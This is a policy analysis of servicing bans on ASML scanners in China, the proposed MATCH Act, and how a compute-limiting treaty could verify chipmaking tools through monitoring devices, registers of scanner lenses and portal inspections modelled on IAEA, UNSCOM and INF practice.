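A servicing ban would affect many machines, though published counts differ. The AI Futures Project says China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. Chiu says the country relies on 343 for advanced chipmaking.

ASML's sales figures help explain the lower number. According to its annual reports, the company sold 81 immersion scanners in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported China's shares of those sales, which work out to about 21, 56 and 90 machines, or roughly 167 over three years. Another 13 in 2021 would bring the total to 180. The AI Futures figure almost certainly covers only immersion scanners, since China bought about 250 ASML scanners of all types in 2024 alone.

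The figure of 343 appears to cover a longer period and more than one manufacturer. It comes from a Tom's Hardware article, which reports that 270 ASML scanners can make 7 nm chips. The difference between 167 and 270 may mostly be machines that China bought before 2022 or after 2024. Neither total shows how many machines are running today, since some may have broken down and fabs may have dismantled others for parts or research. ASML can check this better than anyone else outside China, provided its engineers can still visit.

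### Dutch licences

ASML exports its scanners from the Netherlands, so the Dutch government controls this trade. Dutch licensing has stopped deliveries of many newer immersion models to China and limited which fabs can buy the rest. Chinese companies could still obtain the NXT:1980Di in 2026.

These licences also give the Dutch government some control over servicing. Under EU law, sending controlled software or technical data abroad counts as an export, even if it is sent electronically. Dutch officials can therefore refuse an update or instructions that an engineer in China needs. But an engineer who already works in Wuxi and has the necessary parts and knowledge may not need anything new from the Netherlands, so Dutch control over repairs is probably weaker than over sales.

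Licensing is better than a complete servicing ban for tracking where the machines are. The government can allow routine maintenance, refuse upgrades, and keep a record of what it has approved.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would give the US government much more control over servicing. Under the April version, the government would have 150 days to persuade allies to match its restrictions, and could extend that deadline once by up to 90 days. If the allies did not match them, it would apply American export controls to their machines. The controls would cover any foreign-made tool with American content, however little, which in practice includes ASML's scanners. The law would expire after five years.

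The April version would restrict servicing in two ways. Servicing listed equipment, including every immersion scanner, would require a licence anywhere in China, and officials would normally refuse one. The same rule would cover almost all foreign tools in advanced fabs and in any plant that SMIC, Huawei or any of several other named companies has ever owned or controlled. Existing foreign-owned fabs in China would be exempt.

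The US House of Representatives defined servicing broadly in this version, to include installation, repair, diagnosis, software updates, training and technical advice, whether in person or remote. The restrictions would also apply to Chinese toolmakers' plants, so foreign companies could not easily supply those plants with parts or maintain their foreign equipment.

Representative Michael Baumgartner, who introduced the April bill, offered a milder version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It allowed 240 days for negotiations with allies. Servicing would still need a licence, but officials would not have to refuse one.

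In November the Dutch government formally rejected the MATCH Act, citing national sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), it called the proposed reach of American law unacceptable between partners. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress. In early December Prime Minister Rob Jetten, who had described the restrictions as "extremely unwise", announced a direct appeal to American lawmakers (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

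China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The company argues that a forced cut-off would speed up the development of Chinese equipment, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese account of a DigiTimes report.

As of December 5, 2026, the bill was not yet law, but its chances had improved because congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators kept the 150 days but softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright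 ban. According to Semafor, the White House had opposed the bill during the summer. Congress still had to vote on the final package.

### The case for ending service

Supporters of the bill want to stop China from making advanced chips with machines it already owns, which new export restrictions alone would leave running. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, argues that DUV scanners need constant attention from the engineers who build them, and that without it Huawei's existing machines could become obsolete within a few years.

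Chiu adds that foreign servicing helps China develop its own scanners. One likely reason is that a new scanner needs a working production line around it. Reliable etching and measurement tools make it easier for engineers to tell whether a fault on a wafer comes from the scanner. Chiu believes that the US government could act under existing export rules.

These are serious arguments, especially for someone who thinks an AI agreement with China is unlikely. But ASML's objection has some merit, despite the company's financial interest. Chinese fabs have mostly avoided domestic scanners because ASML's are more productive. A fab that can no longer maintain its ASML machines has a much stronger reason to help a domestic toolmaker improve its scanners. The ban could reduce China's chip output for several years and still end China's need for foreign scanners sooner.

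### What a ban would cost in knowledge

A servicing ban would also cut off much of the information foreign toolmakers get about their machines, because it would end repair visits, remote diagnosis and orders for parts. Toolmakers would still know what they had sold, but they would have no routine way to check whether a machine had moved. This assessment is an inference from the bill's definition of servicing and from how toolmakers collect information.

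Chinese fabs are replacing foreign process tools before foreign scanners, so ASML's engineers may be among the last foreigners who regularly visit some production lines. A servicing ban would end their visits years before domestic scanners are likely to make their work unnecessary.

The lost knowledge would matter because fabs would probably keep some unserviced scanners running with stored parts, local technicians and components from other scanners. It would matter less if every unserviced scanner soon stopped working, since inspectors have little reason to worry about a machine that cannot make chips. After a few years, ASML would not know which machines were running, which had been moved and which had been taken apart. An inspectorate that arrived later would have to work this out from old sales records and its own searches.

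The April bill would help somewhat by requiring US agencies to send Congress an annual list of the Chinese facilities under restriction and the companies that own them. But the list wouldn't cover individual machines, and the bill doesn't require toolmakers to record each scanner's location, condition and total use before servicing stops. That record would be valuable to future inspectors, and toolmakers could prepare much of it during the 150 days.

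The softer version of the servicing ban that negotiators reportedly agreed on could even improve outside knowledge if officials approved a reasonable number of requests. To get permission for a repair, ASML would presumably have to tell the US government which machine needed work and where it was, details the company may now keep to itself. But the information would not go to a neutral inspectorate, and Chinese fabs might prefer to do without the repair. If officials refused nearly every request, the result would be close to a ban.

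The table shows how much information would remain outside China in four cases. It assumes that Chinese companies do not share their own records.

| Type of machine in China | Sales and export records | Service visits and machine data | Orders for parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, with foreign service | Available from the toolmaker and often from its government | Available when the fab allows visits or shares data; the extent for DUV scanners is unclear | Available from the toolmaker |
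| Foreign, without foreign service | Available for the original sale, but increasingly out of date | None after service ends | None from the toolmaker; second-hand dealers may have some records |
| Domestic, with foreign parts | None for the finished machine | None, unless a foreign component supplier provides support | Available from component suppliers, but intermediaries may hide the buyer and the final fab is usually unknown |
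| Fully domestic | None | None | None |

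## Monitoring devices that a treaty could put on the tools

Inspectors would need their own source of information about fully domestic tools. One option is to put a monitoring device on every tool that the host state has declared to the inspectorate. The device could be a simple numbered seal or a locked box of sensors that counts how often the tool runs.

A customer can refuse a toolmaker's telemetry, whereas a treaty would require the fab to accept a monitoring device, and removing it would break the agreement. The device would report to the inspectorate, which, unlike a toolmaker, has no sales to protect. But the inspectorate would know much less about the machine than ASML knows about its own scanners, because the host state's industry would have designed the machine.

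The MIRI draft treaty could accommodate monitoring devices on chipmaking tools, but Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would have to write. Nobody appears to have built or tested such a device for a treaty, so the best evidence on whether one could work comes from past weapons inspections and research on monitoring data centres.

### What a device could measure

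The simplest check is whether a tool is still where the host state says it is. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mentions a cheap way to identify AI chips that would also work for tools. Inspectors stick on a patch of glitter, which sets in a random pattern, then photograph it and compare it with the photograph at the next visit. Between visits, a camera or motion sensor could report that the machine had moved.

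The inspectorate can also check a tag's rough location from a distance by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the tag is within 150 km of the sender. This can confirm that a tool is still in the right region, but not that it is in the same building.

A tag shows only its own location, and scanners can be taken apart into modules, so the inspectorate would have to decide which part counts as the machine. The projection lens is a good candidate because it is one of the hardest parts to make, and a seal across the joint between lens and frame would show whether someone had separated them. Location data don't measure a tool's output. They reveal little confidential information, although a map of every tool in a fab could show a competitor how the production line is laid out.

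An electricity meter on a machine's supply cable shows whether the machine is running, without access to its interior or software. This evidence is most convincing when the machine is supposed to be off. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists electricity monitoring as one way to verify that a fab has shut down. Meters on individual tools could also verify that one scanner is idle in a working fab.

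Power is a rougher guide for a machine in use. A scanner draws power even while it waits for wafers, because it must keep its lens and moving parts at a steady temperature. An etching tool gives a clearer signal, since many models switch on a plasma for each wafer. However, a detailed power trace also shows the length and strength of each plasma step, which are part of the fab's recipe. Harack and colleagues describe a similar problem in data centres, where measuring a processor's power use 1,000 times a second can leak the data it is working on, but they don't think aggregated readings carry the same danger. Hourly totals would protect a fab's recipes too, but they would not let inspectors pick out individual wafers.

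The light source is a better guide to a scanner's output. Immersion scanners use a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second. The laser already counts its own pulses, because some of its parts wear out after billions of them. A treaty device could make a separate count with a small light detector near the beam. If P is the number of pulses in a day, p is the number it takes to expose one wafer once, and e is the number of exposures each finished wafer needs, then the number of finished wafers is

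W = P / (p × e).

Suppose the detector counts 100 million pulses in a day, each exposure takes 30,000 pulses and each wafer needs 40 exposures (illustrative figures). The scanner has then made about 3,333 exposures, enough for about 83 finished wafers. A real estimate would be less certain, because some layers need more light than others and some processes need more exposures. If an exposure could take 25,000 to 35,000 pulses and a wafer could need 40 to 60 exposures, the same pulse count could mean anywhere from about 48 to 100 wafers.

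At its rated speed, a modern ASML scanner could complete 177 wafers a day if each needed 40 exposures, which is well above even the top of that range. A daily pulse count would therefore tighten the limit considerably while revealing little except the fab's production volume. The exact timing of the pulses would reveal more, such as how much light each layer receives.

Counting wafers is more direct and also works for process tools. Wafers travel around a fab in closed boxes that usually hold 25, and a robot unloads them at each tool. A sensor at the loading port could count them as they go in and out. Many scanners also exchange wafers directly with an attached machine that coats and develops the resist, so these scanners would need a second counter.

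Counting visits to a scanner would not show how many wafers a fab processed, because the same wafer returns dozens of times. A thousand visits could mean 25 wafers with 40 exposures each, or 100 wafers of a simpler chip with 10 each. To tell these apart, the device would have to read the serial number marked on each wafer. But serial numbers collected from every tool would let someone reconstruct the order of the steps in the fab's process, which is one of its most valuable secrets.

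None of these measurements shows what a chip is for. To help inspectors find out, the device could record which patterned plate the scanner used for each exposure, and inspectors could compare the plates with a list of approved designs. The fab's customers would probably find that far more intrusive than a count.

Finally, a device can show whether someone has opened the machine. For example, an optical fibre looped through a panel stops carrying light when someone cuts or disconnects it. This protects the other measurements and may reveal an upgrade, but it is not evidence of output. Tools need frequent maintenance, so seals on every panel would cause constant alarms. It would be more useful to seal the sensors, the light source and a few critical joints. The record of openings would also show how often the machine breaks down, which a new toolmaker may not want its competitors to know.

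### Data that the tools already report

Modern fab tools already send much of this information to the fab's software, using standards from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. The most common set, SECS/GEM, defines the messages that a tool and the software exchange and how the tool has to respond. It lets the software choose a recipe, start a job, and receive a report when a wafer arrives or an alarm goes off. Related standards follow each wafer through the tool and record how long the tool spends producing, waiting or under repair. A newer set, Interface A or Equipment Data Acquisition, lets several programs collect detailed data without controlling the tool.

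An inspectorate could ask to receive the data that the tools already send to others. This would be cheap because it needs no new sensors. It would also work for both domestic and foreign tools, since a domestic toolmaker that wants to sell to existing fabs has good reason to support the standards those fabs use.

The numbers come from the tool's own computer, which is a weakness because the domestic toolmaker writes the software, the fab administers it, and the host state has authority over both. The industry has worked on making tools more secure against outsiders. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards* (LaPedus, 2020) describes two SEMI standards, then in development, that were meant to protect fabs from cyberattacks, viruses and theft of designs. An inspectorate, however, has to consider that the fab itself may be dishonest.

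Digital signatures do not remove this weakness. SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* describes how signatures could link a chip's design files, its manufacturing data and the finished chip, so that an independent party could check them. A signature proves which computer sent a number and that nobody has changed it since, but the number could already have been false when the computer signed it.

A separate sensor is better evidence because it measures a physical effect of the machine's work, such as light or the passage of a wafer. Inspectors can also compare its readings with the tool's own log. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar comparison for data centres. The operator declares what its AI chips have computed, and the declared jobs have to add up to a total estimated separately from power meter readings. On a scanner, inspectors would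 compare the exposures in the log with the pulses at the light source. The host state would have to explain any mismatch, though a mismatch would not prove cheating.

### A device that both sides can trust

The host state may fear that the device could be used to steal manufacturing secrets or could stop the machine, while the inspectorate may fear that the host state has rigged it to give false readings. If either side builds the device alone, the other has to be able to check it.

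One solution is for the parties to design the monitoring device together. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams worked together on nuclear verification equipment during the Cold War. They also suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders who find flaws in it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which concerns secure hardware for AI chips, recommends giving the other side's experts the design documents and source code and going through each design decision with them. The experts would investigate any choice that looked suspicious and had no good justification.

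Reviewing a design does not prove that the finished device matches it, which is a serious problem for devices that contain advanced chips. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to check a chip with tens of billions of transistors without destroying it, or how to prove that two such chips are identical. Much simpler chips, with larger features and a single layer, can be imaged reliably. A pulse counter or power meter needs very little computing, so it could use such simple chips. In this respect, a device for scanners should be easier to build than one that must keep up with an AI processor.

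The host state could also take some of the devices apart to look for hidden changes. Suppose the inspectorate supplies 100 devices and the host state picks 20 at random to dismantle. If 10 of the 100 had been altered, the host state would find at least one of them about 90% of the time. If only one had been altered, the chance would be 20%. A single altered device might be enough to spy on a fab, so the host state would also want to limit what every device can measure and send.

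Once the device is running, it has to sign its reports with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The inspectorate holds a matching public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one. Each report would include the time and a serial number, so that a missing or repeated report would be obvious.

Signatures can be trusted only if the key is well protected. Harack and colleagues distinguish tamper resistance, which makes a device harder to alter, from tamper evidence, which makes alterations visible afterwards. Both are very difficult to achieve against a government with plenty of time and money. Harack and colleagues suggest using several sensors, each with its own key, because an attacker would then have to defeat all of them and keep their readings consistent. A scanner, for example, could have separate devices to monitor power, light and wafers.

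Inspectors also need a rule for what to do when a device stops reporting. Harack and colleagues point out that AI chips often fail, so a lost connection is not reliable evidence of tampering, and the same would be true of a sensor in a fab. The agreement could give inspectors the right to visit within a few days and require the fab to leave the machine off until they arrive. The fab would then have a strong reason to keep the device working, but it would also lose production whenever the device broke by itself. A second device would reduce those losses.

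### What leaves the fab

Inspectors do not need most of the data the sensors collect. To enforce a limit on output, they may only need to know whether a fab's scanners made more than a certain number of exposures in a month. A small computer inside the fab could add up the readings and send that answer, or a rounded total, in a digitally signed message, while the detailed data stayed in a locked store. The host state could check each message before it left, as long as any change to the contents would break the signature.

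This arrangement needs a way to resolve disputes without the host state handing over all its data. Each day, the device could send the inspectorate a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the full data. The string reveals nothing useful about the data, and in practice nobody can find different data that produce the same string. If inspectors doubted a monthly total, they could pick a few hours at random and ask to see the readings. They could then check those readings against the string to see whether the host state had altered them.

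A jointly verified data centre on neutral territory, which Harack and colleagues propose for AI models, might help with more sensitive checks, such as comparing wafer serial numbers across several tools. Both sides would approve the program that ran there, and only its result would come out. Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about chip production. Leading chipmakers depend on trade secrets, and their home governments would see exposing them as an economic and possibly a military risk. Unlike a device that follows individual wafers, one that only counts pulses avoids most of this problem.

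The host state would also want proof that the device cannot switch the tool off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that countries will reject any design that gives a single state or body the power to enforce the rules, however good the technology is. It mentions a proposal under which AI chips would need a licence approved by a majority of a group of governments. For chipmaking tools, it would be simpler to leave enforcement out of the device. A light detector and a clamp around a power cable can monitor a tool without being connected to its controls.

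### Repairs and upgrades

Maintenance would be a bigger problem on scanners than on most of the equipment that inspectors monitor now. Harack and colleagues propose that inspectors return to a data centre only when the operator wants to replace or rearrange hardware, or for random or special checks. Scanners need much more servicing, especially new domestic models whose makers are still correcting faults. If 300 scanners each needed one repair a month that broke a seal, inspectors would have to make 3,600 visits a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has made about 3,000 field verifications in a year worldwide.

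The sensors should therefore go where engineers rarely need to work. If a repair has to disturb a sensor, the fab could notify the inspectorate, record the work on a camera that both sides trust, and have an inspector replace the seal later. Inspectors would have to be present only for the most sensitive work, such as replacing the lens or the light source.

Upgrades can also make an accurate reading misleading. If a new light source delivers more energy per pulse, the scanner needs fewer pulses for each wafer, and the old formula underestimates output. The host state would have to declare the change, and inspectors would run a batch of test wafers to find the new value of p. Every new scanner model would need the same test. Testing could take up much of the inspectors' time in the first few years, when domestic toolmakers may change their designs several times.

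### Nuclear inspectors' equipment

The IAEA has by far the most experience with devices that run without an inspector present. Its cameras and radiation detectors can record operations that take weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, according to an IAEA overview. The cameras sit in tamper-evident containers and have batteries that last through long power cuts. They either send encrypted data to the agency or store it until the next inspection.

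According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency's safeguards department had about 55,600 pieces of equipment in June 2025. The equipment had cost more than €259 million and supported the department's work in 59 states. Its cameras, electronic seals and unattended monitors were available more than 99.9% of the time. This figure measures breakdowns, so it shows that such equipment can be very reliable, but not that it would withstand a state determined to defeat it.

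The equipment was especially useful in Ukraine, where the war kept inspectors away from some nuclear sites. Cameras, seals and remote monitors helped the agency maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of the material between checks. ESARDA (2021), the European association for research on nuclear safeguards, notes that a seal also preserves the result of an earlier measurement, so inspectors do not have to repeat it. An intact seal on a scanner could show that the last test of the scanner's light source was still valid.

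Some newer IAEA equipment could be adapted for fabs. The agency has laser curtains at five facilities in four states. They detect anyone entering a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal every container. A curtain around a room of idle scanners could work the same way. For seven Canadian facilities, the agency has also approved software that finds the relevant images in surveillance footage. This would help inspectors review thousands of hours of video from loading ports.

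The comparison with nuclear monitoring is limited because wafers for AI chips give off no signal like the radiation that often lets a detector confirm nuclear material is inside a container. Installing monitoring equipment can also be slow, even in a friendly country. In 2025, the IAEA and Canada were still discussing the equipment for some of Canada's reactor sites and who would pay for it.

### Tagged machine tools in Iraq

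United Nations inspectors in Iraq faced a problem closer to that of monitoring chipmaking tools, because the factory machines they monitored had both permitted and forbidden uses. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. It also approved a long-term monitoring plan, which Iraq accepted in late 1993. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the IAEA listed equipment that could serve the banned programmes, including precision machine tools. They tagged many of the machines, put cameras in the workshops and ran a monitoring centre in Baghdad. Iraq had to report when it moved the equipment.

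The system had a serious test in the autumn of 1997, when Iraq barred American inspectors and UNSCOM suspended its visits. In November Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, told the Security Council that Iraq had moved important equipment out of the cameras' view. Someone also seemed to have covered lenses and turned off lights. Iraq said it had moved the machines to protect them from possible air strikes. The cameras gave a warning within days, but they could not show where the machines had gone or what Iraq was doing with them. UNSCOM could not find that out until its inspectors returned later in the month.

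Monitoring ended when the inspectors left in December 1998, and they came back only for a few months before the American-led invasion of 2003. In October 2004 the IAEA reported that satellite images showed the dismantling of entire buildings that had held tagged milling machines, lathes and other precision equipment. The agency could identify the missing machines from its lists, but it could not use the tags to locate them without regular visits.

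After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not rebuilt its nuclear weapons programme in the 1990s. Monitoring probably helped prevent it, but it is hard to say how much, because Iraq was also under heavy sanctions and had lost much of its equipment. Iraq had also accepted such intrusive monitoring after losing a war, and a large chipmaking country would have much more power to refuse it.

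### From research to a working device

Research on data centres has already produced part of the design for a treaty device. Joint review, signed reports, tamper-evident boxes and commitments would all work on a chipmaking tool with little change. Inspectors would also have far fewer machines to monitor, since China relies on a few hundred immersion scanners, whereas Harack and colleagues worry about inspecting millions of AI chips. The measurement is easier too, because an inspector needs to count a scanner's exposures rather than establish what a general-purpose processor has computed.

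Process tools are more numerous, so an inspectorate would probably have to treat them differently. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) study how to show that nobody has secretly altered a chip during design or production. They find that no single technique is enough, and recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the most critical chips. They also favour having neutral organisations verify the results, and sharing data in ways that don't reveal secrets. For tools, the same approach might mean a full set of sensors on every immersion and EUV scanner, wafer counters on selected etching and deposition tools, and simple tags on the rest.

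Most of the parts for such a device, such as power meters, light detectors, cameras and seals, are ordinary products. Nobody has shown that they work together on a scanner in a cleanroom, where a device must not shed dust or disturb a machine that positions wafers to within nanometres. Nobody has published a test in which experts try to defeat them, either. Versions for data centres have received more attention but are not ready. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures as remaining work, and Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the methods in their report need years of research.

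Scher and Thiergart add that more access can often replace missing technology. Until a device is ready, inspectors could stay in the fab, read each laser's pulse counter themselves and watch the loading ports with ordinary cameras. That would cost more and reveal more than a finished device would.

A test could begin before a treaty is signed. A chipmaker or research centre in any country could fit sensors to one immersion scanner for a few months and compare the results with its own production records. According to Harack and colleagues, the equipment later used to verify the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was in development years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Starting before China's domestic scanners enter mass production would also help, because a toolmaker could make room for a light detector much more easily in a new design than in a finished machine.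 The IAEA similarly tries to plan its monitoring while a nuclear facility is still being designed.

Even a perfect device can monitor only the tool it is attached to. If a host state declared 300 scanners but built 320, accurate devices on the declared 300 would give inspectors correct figures for those machines but would not reveal the other 20. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem. Baker found that the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon before 1991 despite regular inspections.

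## Inspectors inside the toolmakers' plants

Inspectors could catch such a gap by counting scanners at the plants that build them, because all the machines pass through a few assembly halls before delivery. Afterwards, several hundred may be running in many fabs, and a dishonest host state can leave a fab off its list. With a count from the assembly halls, inspectors would know that 20 scanners were missing before they began to search.

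China probably has few such halls so far. DIGITIMES's *Shanghai rises as China's lithography hub* (2026) links the city's new role to SMEE, Huawei and a growing number of rivals. Shenzhen's government backs Yuliangsheng. The number of plants could grow, because Beijing seems willing to fund several competing projects.

### From the lens maker to the fab

Toolmakers buy most of a scanner's parts from other companies. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML has about 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV scanners contains more than 100,000 components. Inspectors could not track every component, so they would do better to track two or three that every scanner needs and very few plants can make.

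The projection lens is the best candidate for this, as it is for a location tag. It is a heavy barrel of large glass elements, which the maker has to polish and align almost perfectly. Each immersion scanner has exactly one, which normally lasts as long as the machine. Carl Zeiss makes ASML's lenses. In China, many suppliers of scanner parts grew out of universities and state research institutes, such as the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics.

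An inspector at the lens maker's plant could put a number on each finished lens barrel and record it in a register. The maker also measures the small optical errors that remain in every lens. These errors differ from lens to lens, so a sealed copy of the measurements could identify a lens even if someone removed its number.

Counting lasers could give inspectors a second count of the tools. Few companies can make a 193 nm laser powerful and stable enough for chip production, and ASML bought its supplier, Cymer, in 2013. The count would be less exact than for lenses, because fabs replace worn laser modules and may keep spares. A project at Tsinghua University is trying to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator. If it succeeds, EUV tools that use this light would have no laser-driven source for inspectors to count.

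The wafer stage carries the wafer under the lens and positions it to within nanometres. Most modern scanners have two, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. Stages of this quality are scarce, but they consist of motors, magnets and position sensors that other industries also use. An inspector might struggle to tell a scanner's stage from one meant for a measurement tool.

The toolmaker mounts all these parts on a frame in a cleanroom, connects them and exposes test wafers. This is the best time for the main count, because the scanner is complete and in one place, and its performance shows which model it is. Inspectors could register its lens, laser and stages together as one machine and seal the joint between the lens and the frame.

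The toolmaker then takes the scanner apart for shipping. An EUV scanner travels in about 40 containers. Once it is crated, inspectors at the gate can't easily tell whether a shipment holds one scanner or parts of two, but they can still count lenses and seal the crates. At the fab, engineers spend weeks or months putting the machine back together. An inspector who opened the seals there and read the number on the lens could confirm that the right scanner had arrived.

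The lens register would work like a bank account. For any period,

lenses made = lenses in shipped scanners + lenses in unfinished scanners + spares + scrapped lenses + unexplained lenses.

Suppose the lens plant makes 50 lenses in a year. The assembly plant has shipped 42 scanners, has three more in its assembly hall, keeps two spare lenses and has scrapped one. That accounts for 48 lenses, so inspectors would ask about the other two. If two lasers were also missing, someone might have built two scanners elsewhere. If every laser was accounted for, a mistake in the lens plant's books would be more likely.

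The register would also have to start with every scanner lens in the country, old or new. Chinese engineers have already used parts from old foreign scanners in their EUV prototype, and a lens from a retired ASML machine could end up in an undeclared scanner.

### Why etching and deposition tools are harder

Process tools have no part as useful to count as the projection lens. A typical etching tool is a group of vacuum chambers around a robot that moves wafers between them. Its pumps, valves and gas controllers also go into machines that make solar panels and displays, so inspectors would learn very little from counting them. Electrostatic chucks are more specialised, but they wear out, and their makers sell many replacements.

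It isn't obvious what inspectors should count, because a fab can buy an etching tool with two chambers and add two more later, which may double the tool's output without adding a machine. Many process tools are also small enough to leave the plant in one truck, alongside similar equipment for other industries.

Fabs also buy many more process tools than scanners, and from more makers. Only one or two Chinese companies are close to producing immersion scanners in quantity, while several already sell process tools.

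A permanent team at each of these companies would be expensive and would still miss a good deal. For most process tools, an inspectorate would probably have to rely on sales declarations and occasional visits. This weakness is limited because a hidden fab would still need scanners, and the plants that build scanners should face the strictest checks.

### Three grades of access

The least intrusive arrangement combines declarations with visits. A legal model for it is the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic safeguards agreement with the agency. The basic agreement concentrates on nuclear material, but the protocol, whose model text dates from 1997, also covers some factories that may never hold any. A state has to declare every place that makes centrifuge rotor tubes or assembles centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium). It also has to describe the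 scale of the work at each place and update the description every year.

If the agency has a question about one of these declarations, it can ask to visit, normally with 24 hours' notice. The state can protect commercial secrets during the visit as long as the agency can still resolve its question.

A scanner agreement could copy the duty to declare manufacturing, but the declarations would need more detail. "Scale of operations" could mean a rough annual total, while a tool register needs a number for each machine. The Additional Protocol also forbids the agency to check declarations mechanically or systematically, while inspectors of scanner plants would want to make random visits.

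If a scanner spends three months in the assembly hall and inspectors visit at four random times a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within those three months is 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 68%. With 12 visits, it is about 97%. Both figures assume that inspectors can enter every hall and would notice an extra machine. A toolmaker that expected such visits might build the extra machine somewhere else.

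Portal monitoring is stricter because inspectors check everything that leaves, all year, though they may never go inside. Scanners are built slowly enough to make this practical. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, or about two a week. The main risk at the gate is that a scanner could leave in pieces among other cargo.

Cameras monitoring the production of key parts would give the earliest warning, since a lens is made months before the scanner that will contain it. They would also help detect a scanner assembled in an undeclared hall, provided its lens came from a declared plant. But they would bring inspectors close to the toolmaker's most valuable knowledge.

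### Votkinsk and Magna

Inspectors have already spent many years at the gates of missile plants. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It also let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) is a history of the American inspection agency. Its chapter on the two plants is online as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

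The American team went to Votkinsk, about 1,000 km from Moscow. The plant there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty permitted. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars, but the second stage was 2.87 m long on the SS-20 and 3.07 m on the SS-25. The Americans wanted to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving in an SS-25 canister, and they had to check this from outside the plant.

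The inspection protocol in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* set rules for monitoring what left a plant. Each plant needed an agreed perimeter and one main portal, with at most one road and one railway line. Any vehicle that could hold a banned missile or its longest stage had to leave through the portal. The plant could have two other exits, which the inspectors fitted with sensors. Aircraft could land inside the perimeter only in an emergency.

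Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left. If it was too small or too light to carry a banned missile, they let it go. If it was large enough but the host declared that it held no missile, they could look inside, and the host had to show that any large covered object was harmless. If it carried a declared missile, they could weigh and measure the canister and image its contents. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened at the front and measure the missile's stages, but the missile stayed inside.

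Most of the work was routine. The Soviet team watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. Harahan reports that 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. The Soviet inspectors checked large cargo with a measuring tape and a rod, and walked along the two-mile fence at random times. The Americans relied more on technology. They had 28 television cameras at Votkinsk, while the Soviet team had four at Magna, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Installing the basic equipment at Votkinsk took about a year.

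The worst dispute was over CargoScan, an American X-ray system that measured a missile's second stage through the canister. Harahan explains that Soviet officials had to approve the system's technical documents, and later its equipment and operating procedures, before the Americans could use it. The Americans installed the last components in January 1990, about a year and a half after the inspections began. In February, Soviet officials raised concerns about the data tapes, the joint procedures and radiation safety.

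On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the Soviet side would not let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building at the portal, under American watch, while their governments discussed the problem. On March 9 plant officials took it away without a scan and sent out two more railcars in the same way. Harahan writes that the inspectors had the first canister opened, as the treaty allowed, and checked the other two railcars by hand. The US secretary of state protested formally. Experts from both governments then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

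The technical problems were fairly easy to solve once both governments wanted a solution. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also finds that success in such disputes often depends more on politics than on technology. The delay still caused political damage. Opponents of the treaty in Washington, including Senator Jesse Helms, used it to argue that nobody could verify such agreements, according to The Moscow Times (2015). An inspectorate for scanners should therefore have its equipment approved before the agreement takes effect.

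INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001. *The Role of Verification in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Dispute*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that the parties then depended on satellites and had no agreed procedure for a special inspection. This was a serious gap when the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile.

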